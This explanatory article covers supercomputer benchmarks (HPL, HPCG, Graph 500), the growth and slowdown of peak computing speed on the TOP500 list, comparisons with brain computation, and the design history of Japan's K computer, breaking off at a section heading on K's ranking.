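# Supercomputer speed and the human brain: the K computer, the growth of peak computation, and forecasts of brain-scale hardware

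## What does a supercomputer's speed measure, and what does "brain-scale" mean?

A supercomputer is a machine in which thousands of processors work on one problem at the same time and exchange results over a fast network. Scientists use supercomputers to forecast weather, design aircraft and simulate materials. AI forecasters have long used their speed to predict when hardware should stop being the obstacle to human-level AI. They estimate how much computation a human brain performs and extend the trend in the fastest computer's speed until it reaches that level. Japan's K computer is a landmark in that literature. In November 2011 it became the first machine to pass 10 quadrillion operations per second on the standard benchmark, matching one of the best-known estimates for the brain. Neuroscientists soon used it for a record simulation of a neuronal network.

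Supercomputers are hard to compare with the brain because a supercomputer's speed depends heavily on what it is computing, and writers use "brain-scale" to mean at least three different things.

### Operations per second

A supercomputer's speed is usually measured in floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. A floating-point operation (FLOP) is one addition or multiplication of two real numbers, each stored as a string of digits and an exponent, much as in scientific notation. The prefixes rise by factors of a thousand, from gigaflop/s (10^9) through teraflop/s (10^12) and petaflop/s (10^15) to exaflop/s (10^18). Machines in the last two classes are called petascale and exascale. A person doing one sum per second would need about 32 million years to match one second of work at one petaflop/s.

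A FLOP/s figure means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the machine uses for each number. A 64-bit number carries about 16 decimal digits and a 16-bit number about three, while an 8-bit number can take only 256 values. Shorter numbers need smaller circuits and less traffic to and from memory, so the same chip can process more of them per second. *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), by Jack Dongarra, who introduced the standard benchmark, covers a machine in Shenzhen that has ranked as the world's fastest since June 2026. It lists peak speeds of about 2.7 exaflop/s with 64-bit numbers, 11 exaflop/s with 16-bit numbers, and 40 quintillion operations per second with 8-bit integers. Physical simulations usually need 64 bits for at least part of the work, because rounding errors accumulate over millions of steps. Artificial neural networks tolerate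 16 or 8 bits, so makers of AI chips quote speeds at those precisions. These speeds are not directly comparable with 64-bit speeds, since LineShine's 8-bit figure is about 15 times its 64-bit figure.

Supercomputer rankings measure speed in 64-bit arithmetic. The main ranking is the TOP500, a list of the 500 fastest machines whose owners submit a result, published twice a year since 1993. It gives two speeds for each machine, Rpeak and Rmax. Rpeak is the theoretical peak, calculated by multiplying the operations a chip can finish per clock tick by the ticks per second and the number of chips. TOP500's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of the Itanium 2, an old Intel chip that finishes four operations per tick at 1.5 billion ticks per second and so has a peak of 6 gigaflop/s. Rmax is the speed the machine reached on a benchmark called HPL. For the five exascale machines in TOP500's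 *June 2026* (2026), Rmax ranged from about half of Rpeak to about four-fifths. These shares are slightly approximate because the list calculates Rpeak from each chip's advertised clock rate, and some chips can run faster for a while.

### How HPL arrives at a number

High-Performance LINPACK (HPL) is a program that solves a large system of linear equations that is dense, meaning every equation contains every unknown. TOP500 calls the benchmark "in some sense, an accident". LINPACK was a library of linear algebra routines, and its 1979 manual had an appendix listing how long 23 computers took to solve a system of 100 equations, to help users estimate how long their own problems would take.

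The method is close to the one that schools teach. Given x + y = 5 and 2x + 5y = 16, subtract twice the first equation from the second. The x drops out, 3y = 6 remains, so y is 2 and x is 3. HPL does this for n equations in n unknowns:

1. The program fills the machine's memory with an n-by-n table of random coefficients.
2. It uses one equation to remove the first unknown from all the others, then one of the remaining equations to remove the next unknown from the rest, and so on. At each stage it picks the equation with the largest coefficient for the unknown in question, which keeps rounding errors small.
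3. It works backwards from the last equation, which has a single unknown left, and recovers the others one at a time.
4. It checks that the answer satisfies the original equations to 64-bit accuracy.

Nearly all the operations occur in the elimination. When m equations remain, the program updates about m^2 coefficients, each with one multiplication and one subtraction, so the stage takes about 2m^2 operations. Summing over m from n down to 1 gives a total of about (2/3)n^3. Working backwards takes only a small multiple of n^2 operations, which is negligible when n is large.

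The speed is that count divided by the run time. Because the count comes from a formula and isn't measured on the machine, the rules have to be strict. Under TOP500's *The Linpack Benchmark*, entrants may not use Strassen's method, which multiplies matrices in fewer operations, or imitate 64-bit arithmetic with integers. They also may not solve the system in low precision and then refine the answer. Each of these would earn credit for 64-bit operations that the machine never performed. A separate benchmark, HPL-MxP, allows the low-precision method, and a different machine is fastest on it. LineShine scores 7.92 exaflop/s there, 3.6 times its HPL result, but comes only fourth, which TOP500 attributes to its lack of accelerator chips.

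Suppose a cluster has four Itanium 2 chips with 256 megabytes of memory each, about one gigabyte in all. A system of 10,000 equations has 100 million coefficients of 8 bytes each, so it takes up 0.8 gigabytes and just fits. Solving it takes (2/3) × 10,000^3, or about 667 billion, operations. If the run takes 40 seconds, Rmax is 667 / 40, or 16.7 gigaflop/s. Each chip has a peak of 6 gigaflop/s, so Rpeak is 4 × 6 = 24 gigaflop/s, and the cluster has reached 69 per cent of it.

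The same calculation works for LineShine, the machine at the top of the list. In the data that Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) publish with the ranking, it has n = 37,647,359 and an Rmax of 2.198 exaflop/s. The run therefore took 3.56 × 10^22 operations and must have lasted about four and a half hours. The coefficients alone took up about 11.3 of the roughly 13 petabytes of memory that Dongarra gives for the whole machine.

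### Why most programs run slower

Few programs come close to four-fifths of peak. TOP500 attributes the high HPL scores to the regularity of the problem. More specifically, HPL can reuse a number many times after fetching it from memory.

Processors do arithmetic far faster than memory can supply the numbers. One LineShine processor has a 64-bit peak of 60.3 teraflop/s, and its fastest memory delivers about 4 terabytes, or half a trillion 64-bit numbers, per second. To run at its peak, the processor must perform about 120 operations on each number it fetches. HPL makes this possible because programmers can cut the big table into square blocks. Multiplying two blocks of 256 by 256 numbers takes 33.6 million operations but involves fewer than 200,000 numbers, counting the result, or about 170 operations per number. The blocks stay in small, fast memory on the chip while the arithmetic units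 work through them.

Much scientific work offers no such reuse. In a model of heat flowing through a solid, each point on the grid interacts only with its near neighbours. The table of coefficients is therefore almost entirely zeros, and the program does one multiplication and one addition with each nonzero coefficient before it must fetch the next. Such a program spends most of its time waiting for memory. In *Toward a New Metric for Ranking High Performance Computing Systems*, Dongarra and Heroux (2013) proposed a second benchmark for this type of work, HPCG (High-Performance Conjugate Gradient). Heroux wrote in the abstract that HPL had become "increasingly unreliable" as a guide to performance on a growing set of applications. According to the *HPCG Specification*, the new benchmark's test problem is mathematically similar to three-dimensional heat diffusion. HPCG Benchmark's *HPCG, HPL,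 STREAMS* notes that arithmetic and memory traffic grow in step as this problem gets larger, so the arithmetic units still have to wait for data. In HPL, by contrast, the arithmetic grows as n^3 and the data only as n^2.

If each LineShine processor reads half a trillion numbers per second and performs two operations on each, it reaches about 1 teraflop/s, under 2 per cent of its peak. The real figure should be lower, because the program usually also has to read an index giving each coefficient's place in the table. The measured HPCG score in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) is 22.0 petaflop/s, or 0.8 per cent of Rpeak. That is the highest in the world, and still was in November 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The gap between machines also depends on the benchmark. Fugaku, a Japanese system from 2020, has a fifth of LineShine's HPL speed but nearly three-quarters of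 its HPCG speed. In Sandia LabNews' *Benchmark developed by Mike Heroux gains adherents*, Heroux likened the two scores to bookends, with other programs falling between them.

Memory on another node is slower still to reach. LineShine has over 22,000 nodes, each a pair of processors with its own memory. A node's network links carry 1.6 terabits per second, one-fortieth of what its two processors can draw from their own fast memory. A single hop through the network takes 1.07 microseconds, during which a node at peak speed could perform almost 130 million operations. Programs that occasionally exchange large blocks of data can do other work during such delays, but this is much harder for programs that send many small messages to unpredictable places.

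Some programs do hardly any arithmetic, and Graph 500, a benchmark for data-intensive computing, is better suited to them. It builds a very large graph, a set of points (vertices) joined by links (edges), and spreads it over the machine's memory. It then picks a starting vertex, visits all its neighbours, then their neighbours, and continues until it has found every vertex within reach. It runs this search from 64 different starting points. The score counts traversed edges per second (TEPS) rather than floating-point operations, so a machine that covers 16 billion edges in two seconds scores 8 billion TEPS. Because a brain is also a vast network along which signals travel, some researchers have used TEPS instead of FLOP/s to compare brains with computers.

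### The brain in a few numbers

A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, cells that send brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other neurons across junctions called synapses. Estimates of the number of synapses run from 10^14 to 10^15, or roughly 1,000 to 10,000 per neuron. On average, each neuron fires perhaps a few spikes per second, while a LineShine core goes through 1.55 billion clock ticks in the same time. The brain runs on about 20 watts, while LineShine drew 42 megawatts for its HPL run, about two million times as much.

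By these figures, if a spike reaches each synapse once per second, the brain handles 10^14 to 10^15 synaptic events per second, and a few times more at higher firing rates. To convert these events to FLOPs, researchers must decide how many arithmetic operations represent each one and whether to count other processes inside the cell. Their published answers differ by many orders of magnitude. "Brain-scale throughput" therefore means a computing speed equal to a particular estimate, which must be named for the term to have a numerical value.

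### Three meanings of "brain-scale"

In forecasts of AI, brain-scale hardware usually means hardware with enough operations per second to do what a brain does, such as recognise a face, follow a conversation or plan a journey. The program need not resemble a brain. This functional requirement matters most for such forecasts, but it is hard to estimate because it depends on the program, and a better algorithm lowers it.

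Neuroscientists are more likely to mean enough operations to simulate the brain's cells one by one. The number of operations depends on how detailed the simulation is. A simple model treats a neuron as a running total that triggers a spike when it crosses a threshold. A more detailed model divides the cell into hundreds of compartments, each with its own voltage, and an even more detailed one tracks molecules. Simulating a system can take far more operations than performing its function. A processor adds two 64-bit numbers in a single operation, but simulating the adding circuit gate by gate takes hundreds, and simulating the voltages in its transistors takes many more. It is unclear how far this applies to neurons, because nobody knows how much of their biological detail contributes to the computation.

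Hardware can also be brain-scale in memory and communication, with enough memory to hold the program or model and links fast enough to keep the processors supplied with data. In a simulation, LineShine's 13 petabytes of memory would provide 130 bytes for each of 10^14 synapses. With 10^15 synapses there would be 13 bytes for each, which is tight for a connection strength, the address of the receiving neuron and a time delay. Running short of memory is worse than running short of speed, because a machine without room for the connections cannot in practice run the model. A slow machine still can, even if it takes minutes to simulate each second of brain time.

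A recent run on LineShine shows how these meanings differ. Dongarra reports that a program called CerebroSim simulated 86 billion spiking neurons and 100 trillion synapses on 18,432 nodes at 24.44 petaflop/s. The simulation had about as many neurons as a human brain and, at the low end of the estimates, as many connections. The speed was about 1.1 per cent of those nodes' 64-bit peak, close to the share of peak that the machine reaches on HPCG, which suggests that the run was limited by moving data rather than by arithmetic. Dongarra gives no figure for how far the simulation ran behind real time, and describes no task that the simulated network performed.

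## How fast have the fastest supercomputers grown?

In 1964 the fastest computer was the CDC 6600, an American machine that did about 3 million floating-point operations per second. LineShine does 2.198 quintillion, more than 700 billion times as many. Over those 62 years, the top speed doubled about every two years until the early 1990s, about every 13 months from then until the K computer in 2011, and about every 23 months since.

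### The record from the CDC 6600 to LineShine

Early speeds are nominal rates, or what the hardware could do in principle. The Cray-1 of 1976 had a nominal rate of 160 megaflop/s, about 50 times that of the CDC 6600. Consistent measurements start with the first TOP500 list in June 1993. According to TOP500's *No 1. system in June 1993*, Hans Meuer and Erich Strohmaier chose 500 entries because they knew of several hundred supercomputers worldwide but doubted that there were a thousand. They required a benchmark result to keep out machines that did not work. The fastest machine on the list was the CM-5 at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, at 59.7 gigaflop/s.

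ASCI Red, at Sandia National Laboratories, passed one teraflop/s in 1997. It was the first product of a US defence computing programme that R&D World's *A Look Back at Top #1 Systems on the TOP500 List* (2015) describes as a completely new source of funds. Japan's Earth Simulator took the lead in 2002. It was almost five times as fast as the previous leader and stayed first for five TOP500 lists in a row. Roadrunner, at Los Alamos, passed one petaflop/s in June 2008.

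| Date | Machine | Country | Rmax | Power (MW) | Gigaflop/s per watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1964 | CDC 6600 | US | about 3 megaflop/s (nominal) | | |
| 1976 | Cray-1 | US | 160 megaflop/s (nominal) | | |
| June 1993 | CM-5 | US | 59.7 gigaflop/s | | |
| June 1997 | ASCI Red | US | 1.07 teraflop/s | | |
| June 2002 | Earth Simulator | Japan | 35.9 teraflop/s | | |
| June 2008 | Roadrunner | US | 1.03 petaflop/s | | |
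| November 2011 | K | Japan | 10.5 petaflop/s | 12.7 | 0.83 |
| June 2020 | Fugaku | Japan | 416 petaflop/s (later 442) | 29.9 | 14.8 |
| June 2022 | Frontier | US | 1.10 exaflop/s (later 1.35) | 24.6 | 55.0 |
| November 2024 | El Capitan | US | 1.74 exaflop/s (later 1.81) | 29.7 | 60.9 |
| June 2026 | LineShine | China | 2.20 exaflop/s | 42.2 | 52.1 |

The power and efficiency columns start with K. Where a machine later improved its score, they refer to the later run.

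Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, was the first machine on the TOP500 list to pass one exaflop/s. It pairs ordinary processors with AMD graphics chips. El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, uses an AMD chip that combines both kinds of core in one package. *Exponential Technologies* (Simon, 2025), a slide deck by one of the TOP500's editors, lists 11,136 nodes for El Capitan with four such chips each, or about 44,500 chips. LineShine has almost as many, since its 13,789,440 cores, at 304 per chip, make 45,360 chips. All of them are general-purpose processors designed in China.

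El Capitan has a higher theoretical peak than LineShine, 2.82 exaflop/s against 2.74 in the June list from TOP500 (2026). LineShine leads because it reached 80 per cent of its peak on HPL, while El Capitan reached 64 per cent. LineShine's chief designer is Lu Yutong, a professor at Sun Yat-sen University (*SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global Ranking*, 2026). The team had announced a target of 2 exaflop/s, which Jon Peddie Research treated as an unverified claim until the HPL result came out (*China's LineShine tops the TOP500*, 2026). In November 2026 TOP500 (2026) reported no change in the top ten.

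### How quickly the leader doubled

The doubling time is the number of elapsed months divided by the number of doublings, which is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the later speed to the earlier one.

- **CM-5 to K.** 10.51 petaflop/s divided by 59.7 gigaflop/s is about 176,000, or 17.4 doublings. June 1993 to November 2011 is 221 months, so the top speed doubled every 12.7 months and grew by 93 per cent a year.
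- **K to LineShine.** 2.198 exaflop/s divided by 10.51 petaflop/s is about 209, or 7.7 doublings. November 2011 to June 2026 is 175 months, so the top speed doubled every 22.7 months and grew by 44 per cent a year.

If growth had continued at the earlier pace, the fastest supercomputer in June 2026 would have run at about 150 exaflop/s, nearly 70 times LineShine's speed.

Rough figures for older machines suggest that growth was unusually fast from 1993 to 2011 and has since returned to roughly its pre-1993 rate. From the CDC 6600 to the CM-5, speed rose about 20,000-fold in 29 years, doubling every 24 months. This compares the CDC 6600's nominal speed with the CM-5's measured speed, but using the CM-5's theoretical peak of 131 gigaflop/s instead gives a similar doubling time of 23 months.

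### Does the slowdown depend on the end points?

A single machine makes a poor end point, because records come in jumps. K was about four times as fast as Tianhe-1A, the Chinese machine that had led the list a year before, so dividing the series at K makes growth look faster before it and slower after it. Dividing at Tianhe-1A in November 2010 gives doubling times of 13.6 months before and 19.2 months after. Dividing at Tianhe-2, another Chinese machine, which reached 33.9 petaflop/s in June 2013, gives 12.6 and 25.9 months. Growth slows either way, but the doubling time lengthens by about 40 per cent with the Tianhe-1A split and more than doubles with the Tianhe-2 split.

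The total speed of all 500 machines and the speed of the 500th-ranked machine are steadier measures. Simon's slides give both for June 1993, and TOP500's *Highlights* (2011) gives them for November 2011. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026) gives the latest values.

| Measure | June 1993 | November 2011 | 2026 | Doubling time before K (months) | Doubling time after K (months) |
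|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest machine | 59.7 gigaflop/s | 10.51 petaflop/s | 2.198 exaflop/s (June) | 12.7 | 22.7 |
| All 500 together | 1.17 teraflop/s | 74.2 petaflop/s | 19.57 exaflop/s (November) | 13.9 | 22.4 |
| 500th place | 422 megaflop/s | 50.9 teraflop/s | 2.857 petaflop/s (November) | 13.1 | 31.0 |

The slowdown is therefore not an artefact of K. It is much worse at the bottom of the list, where it has deepened. Slides from TOP500 (2018) put the 500th-place machine at 716 teraflop/s in June 2018. The speed at that rank has only quadrupled since then, doubling every 51 months, while the list's total speed has doubled about every 25 months.

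The list's editors, Strohmaier, Meuer and colleagues (2015), reached a similar conclusion in *The TOP500 List and Progress in High-Performance Computing*. They fitted exponential curves to the speed of the 500th machine, which multiplied by 1.91 a year until 2008 and by 1.55 a year afterwards. Over 11 years, these rates compound to factors of roughly 1,200 and 120, which the paper rounds to 1,000 and 100. They expected the slower rate to last for the next decade at best, since Moore's law, the steady rise in the number of transistors on a chip, might also falter. Growth has been slower than that. In the 11 years from June 2015 to June 2026, the leader's speed rose 65-fold and that of the 500th machine only 16-fold.

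Published accounts date the slowdown in growth differently because they track different measures. The Next Platform (2019), a trade publication, reported a talk in which Strohmaier dated it to June 2008 for the 500th-ranked system and June 2013 for the combined performance of all 500. *Green HPC* (2024) and *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (Benhari, Denneulin and colleagues, 2025) both found a clear break in the second half of 2013. All of these accounts use the TOP500 list, so they do not independently confirm one another.

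Sources also appear to disagree about whether growth has fallen below Moore's law, because they define the law differently. Benhari and colleagues take it to mean a doubling every two years, and say that speeds since 2013 have followed it exactly. Strohmaier and colleagues take it to mean growth by a factor of 1.59 a year, which is a doubling every 18 months, and put growth after 2008 slightly below it. A total that doubles every 22 months grows faster than the first rate and slower than the second.

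Among exceptional scientific programs, useful speed grew at about the same rate as HPL speed. To check whether HPL was misleading, Strohmaier and colleagues compared each year's leader with the winner of the Gordon Bell Prize, an award for outstanding performance by a real scientific program. From 1993 to 2014, the leaders' HPL speeds grew by a factor of 1.89 a year and the prizewinners' speeds by 1.85. The prizewinners averaged about half the leader's HPL score throughout. Because the committee picks exceptional programs, the comparison provides little evidence about ordinary ones.

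### Where the growth came from

The factors that make up Rpeak can be compared one by one. The CM-5 had 1,024 processors running at 32 megahertz, according to TOP500's *CM-5/1024*, and its peak of 131 gigaflop/s implies four operations per tick. LineShine has 13.8 million cores at 1.55 gigahertz, and the same calculation gives 128 operations per tick. The 37-million-fold rise in Rmax between them therefore breaks down as follows:

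| Source of growth | CM-5 | LineShine | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processor chips | 1,024 | 45,360 | 44 |
| Cores per chip | 1 | 304 | 304 |
| Clock rate | 32 megahertz | 1.55 gigahertz | 48 |
| Operations per tick per core | 4 | 128 | 32 |
| Share of peak reached on HPL | 46% | 80% | 1.8 |

Nearly all the gain from faster clocks came years ago. The Next Platform notes that processors rarely run much above 3.5 gigahertz, with a practical limit of about 5, and that LineShine has a slower clock than Fugaku, which is six years older and runs at 2.2 gigahertz. Recent growth has come from parallelism, with more cores on each chip and more arithmetic units in each core.

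Accelerators take this furthest. These chips, usually graphics processors, apply the same operation to many numbers at once and devote less of their circuitry to controlling the order of operations, so they deliver more arithmetic per watt than conventional processors. In November 2011 only 39 of the 500 machines had them, and by November 2026 291 did. K and LineShine are exceptions at the top of the list, with no accelerators. The Next Platform suggests that accelerators hid some of the slowdown after 2008, but points out that switching to them helps only once. Accelerator clock rates have also stalled.

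Spending also contributed to the growth. Governments paid for most of the record machines, and the largest have become very expensive. Simon cites a 2024 estimate by the analysts Hyperion Research of more than 30 exascale systems worth more than $12 billion in total, or about $400 million each. Strohmaier and colleagues did not track budgets directly, but they counted sockets, which each hold one processor chip. The average number of sockets in a new machine grew by 29 per cent a year until 2008.

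### Why growth slowed

Strohmaier's explanation in 2019 was the end of Dennard scaling. Dennard scaling is the rule that smaller transistors can run faster without making the chip hotter, which the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and colleagues described in 1974. It works because the power a transistor uses to switch is proportional to the product of its capacitance, the square of its voltage, and its clock rate.

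Suppose engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by 30 per cent:

1. The transistor takes up about half the area, and its capacitance falls to 0.7 of the old value.
2. The engineers lower the voltage to 0.7 as well, so its square falls to 0.49.
3. They raise the clock rate by a factor of 1/0.7, or about 1.4.
4. Each transistor now uses 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about half the power. Twice as many fit on the chip, so total power stays the same while every transistor runs 1.4 times as fast.

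This stopped working between about 2005 and 2007. Transistors had become so small that too much current leaked through them, and lowering the voltage further would have made the leakage worse. If the voltage in the example stays the same, each transistor uses as much power as before, and a chip with twice as many produces twice the heat. Chipmakers stopped raising clock rates and used the extra transistors for more cores. For most software, doubling the cores is less useful than doubling the clock rate, which reliably doubles a program's speed, because extra cores help only as far as the work can be divided among them.

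Growth slowed near the bottom of the list before it slowed in the total, and Strohmaier attributed this to differences between buyers. Companies own many of the machines near the bottom, and they stopped buying, or bought smaller systems, as soon as price-performance improved more slowly. National laboratories have fairly stable budgets, so they could save for an extra year or two and then buy a proportionally larger machine, which kept the total on trend until about 2013. The slowdown lasted long after the economy recovered from the recession that began in 2007, which is evidence against some observers' view that the recession caused it.

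In their 2015 analysis, which left out machines with accelerators, Strohmaier and colleagues found that HPL speed per socket grew by a steady 45 per cent a year both before and after 2008, while growth in the number of sockets fell from 29 per cent a year to 7. Together, these give total growth factors of 1.45 × 1.29 = 1.87 a year before 2008 and 1.45 × 1.07 = 1.55 after, close to the fitted rates for 500th place. The immediate cause of the slowdown was therefore slower growth in the size of machines, not in the speed of their chips. The end of Dennard scaling could still be behind this if chips with more cores cost more to buy and run, leaving less money for extra chips. That seems plausible, but the socket counts do not establish it.

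Feldman (2017) was more cautious in *TOP500 Meanderings*, writing that the slowdown had no definitive cause, but he treated power as a major limit. The highest power draw of any system on the TOP500 list had risen from about 2 megawatts in 2007 to nearly 18 in 2017. An owner that outgrows its building's power supply has to build a bigger facility, wait for more efficient hardware or rent capacity elsewhere, any of which delays or shrinks the next machine.

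Owners also keep machines longer. Until 2012, about 190 of the 500 systems were new on each half-yearly list. The machine in last place in November 2011 had ranked 305th six months earlier. Benhari and colleagues count only about 100 new systems a year since 2020, which implies a service life of around five years. The November 2026 list had a record low of 27 new systems. According to The Next Platform's *The Calm Before The Exascale Storm*, some buyers delayed spending while they waited for exascale technology to prove itself.

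Longer service lives are partly a result of slower improvement, since owners have less reason to replace a machine when the new one is only modestly better. They also cannot by themselves explain a permanently lower growth rate. If owners switch from replacing machines every three years to every five, the average machine becomes older and the total falls below its earlier trend. But once the five-year cycle has settled, the total should again grow as fast as the technology and budgets behind it.

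### Speed per watt

K drew 12.66 megawatts to run at 10.51 petaflop/s, or 0.83 gigaflop/s per watt. That was efficient for its time, when systems on the list averaged 0.28. LineShine delivers 52.07 gigaflop/s per watt and draws 42.2 megawatts. The 209-fold rise in speed from K to LineShine is therefore the product of a 63-fold rise in efficiency and a 3.3-fold rise in power. LineShine would need about 2.6 gigawatts at K's efficiency, and would run at about 0.66 exaflop/s if limited to K's power.

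Efficiency doubled every 29 months between the two machines, more slowly than speed did. Semiconductor Engineering's *Supercomputing Efficiency Lags Performance Gains* found the same lag in the 15 years of data since 2008. Higher efficiency than LineShine's is possible. El Capitan reaches 60.9 gigaflop/s per watt, and JUPITER Booster in Germany, which runs at one exaflop/s, reaches 63. Aurora, an American machine about as fast as JUPITER Booster, reaches only 26.

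KAIROS, a small French system, holds the record for efficiency and leads the Green500, which ranks the TOP500's machines by that measure. TOP500 lists it at 73.28 gigaflop/s per watt. At that efficiency, a machine as fast as K would draw about 143 kilowatts. But progress at the top of the Green500 has nearly stopped. Benhari and colleagues report that the best efficiency rose from 4.5 gigaflop/s per watt in late 2013 to 65.39 in 2023, doubling about every two and a half years. It has risen 12 per cent since then.

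If efficiency doesn't improve, speed can rise only as fast as the power supply. Even at KAIROS's efficiency, which large machines rarely match, a 10 exaflop/s machine would need about 136 megawatts. According to the explainer *Dennard scaling*, moving data now takes more power than calculating with it, so better arithmetic units would help less than one might expect.

### Machines missing from the list

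Entry to the TOP500 is voluntary, and Benhari and colleagues note that many systems are absent for political or commercial reasons. Owners also measure and report the speeds of their own systems, with almost no independent checks.

China is the most important case. It had about 75 machines on the list in November 2011. By November 2026 it had 18, against 163 for the United States, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026). Accounts of when it withdrew differ. Jon Peddie Research says China had submitted no HPL result since 2019, while TechSpot (2026) says its most capable systems had been absent since 2023. From 2021 the trade press reported that China already had two exascale machines, Sunway OceanLight and Tianhe-3. Neither has appeared among the list's exascale systems, and TOP500 says LineShine was the only large Chinese machine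 reported in November 2026.

If those reports are right, a Chinese machine passed one exaflop/s about a year before Frontier did. The top speed would then have doubled every 17 or 18 months from K to the Chinese machine, slightly faster than the doubling every 19 months from K to Frontier.

The list's other large gap is companies' AI clusters, few of which have entries. Microsoft's Eagle, ranked seventh, has one, but the entry lacks a power figure.

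Machines missing from the list could shift the recent doubling time by a few months. An unlisted machine twice as fast as LineShine would shorten it from 23 months to 20. But restoring the pace of 1993 to 2011 would require a machine that runs HPL at about 150 exaflop/s. Even at KAIROS's efficiency, that machine would draw 2 gigawatts, almost 50 times as much as LineShine.

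## What was the K computer, and what set it apart?

The K computer came at the end of the fast growth of 1993 to 2011. A Japanese government project built it to run HPL at 10 petaflop/s. RIKEN, a state-funded research institute, led the project and operated the machine in Kobe. K was the world's fastest computer for only a year, but it was unusually good at programs that depend on memory and communication, and it stayed at or near the top of benchmarks of that kind until RIKEN switched it off in 2019.

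### A national project

The project dates from 2006. Japan's science and technology plan of the time made 10 petaflop/s a national target, according to RIKEN's *K computer Achieves Goal of 10 Petaflops* (2011). The target was ambitious, since no machine had yet reached one petaflop/s. The futurist Ray Kurzweil drew on the Japanese plans in his forecasts of brain-scale hardware. Semiconductor Digest (2009) put the cost at ¥115 billion, or $1.21 billion at the then-current exchange rate.

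RIKEN began with three industrial partners, Fujitsu, NEC and Hitachi, and a design that combined two kinds of processor. Fujitsu worked on a scalar processor, which handles numbers one at a time or in small batches, like the chip in an ordinary computer. NEC and Hitachi worked on a vector processor, which applies each instruction to a long row of numbers. The Earth Simulator, Japan's previous record holder, had used NEC's vector processors.

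The project dropped its mixed design during the recession. In May 2009 NEC pulled out of the manufacturing phase. The Japan Times (2009) reported that NEC had just made a net loss of ¥296.65 billion and would have had to spend more than ¥10 billion more on development. Hitachi, NEC's partner in developing the vector processor, left the same day (*Japan's NEC to exit supercomputer project*, 2009). Two months later RIKEN and Fujitsu announced that they would build the whole machine from scalar processors. The new plan kept the 10 petaflop/s target and the 2012 completion date (Fujitsu, *Japan's Next-Generation Supercomputer Configuration Is Decided*, 2009).

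In November 2009 the project nearly lost its funding. The Democratic Party of Japan had recently taken office, and its Government Revitalization Unit was searching the budget for about ¥3 trillion in savings. According to Computerwoche, the panel took about an hour to decide to freeze spending on the supercomputer. *Japan's freeze on supercomputers marks end of era*, in International Business Times, reported that the project had already cost ¥54.5 billion and would probably need another ¥70 billion. The total, ¥124.5 billion, is somewhat more than the figure from May.

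The hearing is famous in Japan for a question from Renho, a member of the upper house: "What's wrong with being the world's No. 2?" Television stations replayed it repeatedly, according to The Japan Times (2010). The question was fair, because a computer's rank doesn't affect how fast it runs a climate model, and first place rarely lasts long. But it was a weak reason to stop the project when almost half the money had been spent and the target was a speed rather than a rank. Scientists protested loudly, the deputy prime minister, Naoto Kan, promised to review the recommendation, and the project went ahead.

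RIKEN chose the name in July 2010. "K" stands for *kei*, the Japanese word for 10^16 (ten quadrillion), the number of operations per second in 10 petaflop/s. According to RIKEN's *K computer takes first place in world* (2011), the character originally meant a large gateway.

### Processors

K had 88,128 processors of a single type, the SPARC64 VIIIfx, which Fujitsu designed. Each had eight cores running at 2 gigahertz, and each core could finish four multiplications and four additions per clock tick. The theoretical peak follows from these numbers:

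1. Eight operations per tick at 2 billion ticks per second give 16 gigaflop/s per core.
2. Eight cores give 128 gigaflop/s per processor.
3. 88,128 processors give 11.28 petaflop/s, which is K's Rpeak.

On the HPL benchmark, the K computer reached 10.51 petaflop/s, or 93 per cent of its theoretical peak, compared with 80 per cent for LineShine. Because K had no accelerators, its programs did not have to move data between an ordinary processor and a graphics chip with its own memory. RIKEN also credited the network and software for K's high efficiency.

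Rpeak slightly overstates the computing power available to researchers. Each of the 864 racks held 102 processors. Six handled input and output, leaving 96 for calculations. The HPL run used all 102 processors in each rack, but an ordinary program could use at most 82,944 in total, with a peak of 10.6 petaflop/s.

Softpedia's *Scientists expect even more performance in the future* (2011) gives the processor's rated power as 58 watts. At that rating, all of K's processors together would draw about 5.1 megawatts, or about 40% of the 12.66 megawatts the machine drew. Most of the power therefore went to other components, such as the memory and the network.

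### Memory and reliability

Each processor had 16 gigabytes of memory, for a total of about 1.4 petabytes. K had a lot of memory for its speed. LineShine is 209 times as fast on HPL but has about nine times as much memory, so K had about 23 times as much memory per unit of speed.

The difference affected the length of the HPL runs, because a larger memory holds a larger system of equations, which takes longer to solve. K's record run took 29 hours and 28 minutes, compared with about four and a half hours for LineShine. K performed about 1.1 × 10^21 operations in that time, at 10.51 petaflop/s. It must have solved a system of about 11.9 million equations, according to the (2/3)n^3 formula, and the coefficients took up 1.13 petabytes, or four-fifths of the memory.

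RIKEN reported that no component failed during the run, which used 88,128 processors for 29 and a half hours, or almost 300 years of processor time. If each processor failed once every 30 years on average, which would be excellent for a home computer, about ten failures would be expected in a run of that length. Fujitsu designed the processors to retry operations that had gone wrong, and cooled them with water, partly because cooler chips fail less often.

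### The Tofu network

Fujitsu called K's network Tofu, short for "torus fusion". In a torus network, each processor has direct links only to its neighbours on a grid, and the ends of the grid join to form rings. A message to a distant processor passes from neighbour to neighbour. This layout needs far less cable than linking every pair of processors, and it suits physical simulations, where each region of space mostly exchanges data with the regions next to it.

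K's grid had six dimensions and is easiest to picture as two three-dimensional grids, one inside the other. The inner grid was a block of 12 processors, arranged 2 by 3 by 2. The outer grid was 24 by 18 by 17 of these blocks, for a total of 88,128 processors. Each processor had ten direct neighbours, four inside its block and six in adjacent blocks. A message needed at most a few dozen hops to reach any other processor, whereas it might have had to pass through tens of thousands of processors if they had all been connected in a single line.

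The extra dimensions also gave messages several routes through each block, so the system could steer them around a broken processor instead of stopping. They let the system divide the machine among users in such a way that each user's section was still a complete grid.

### K's place on the TOP500

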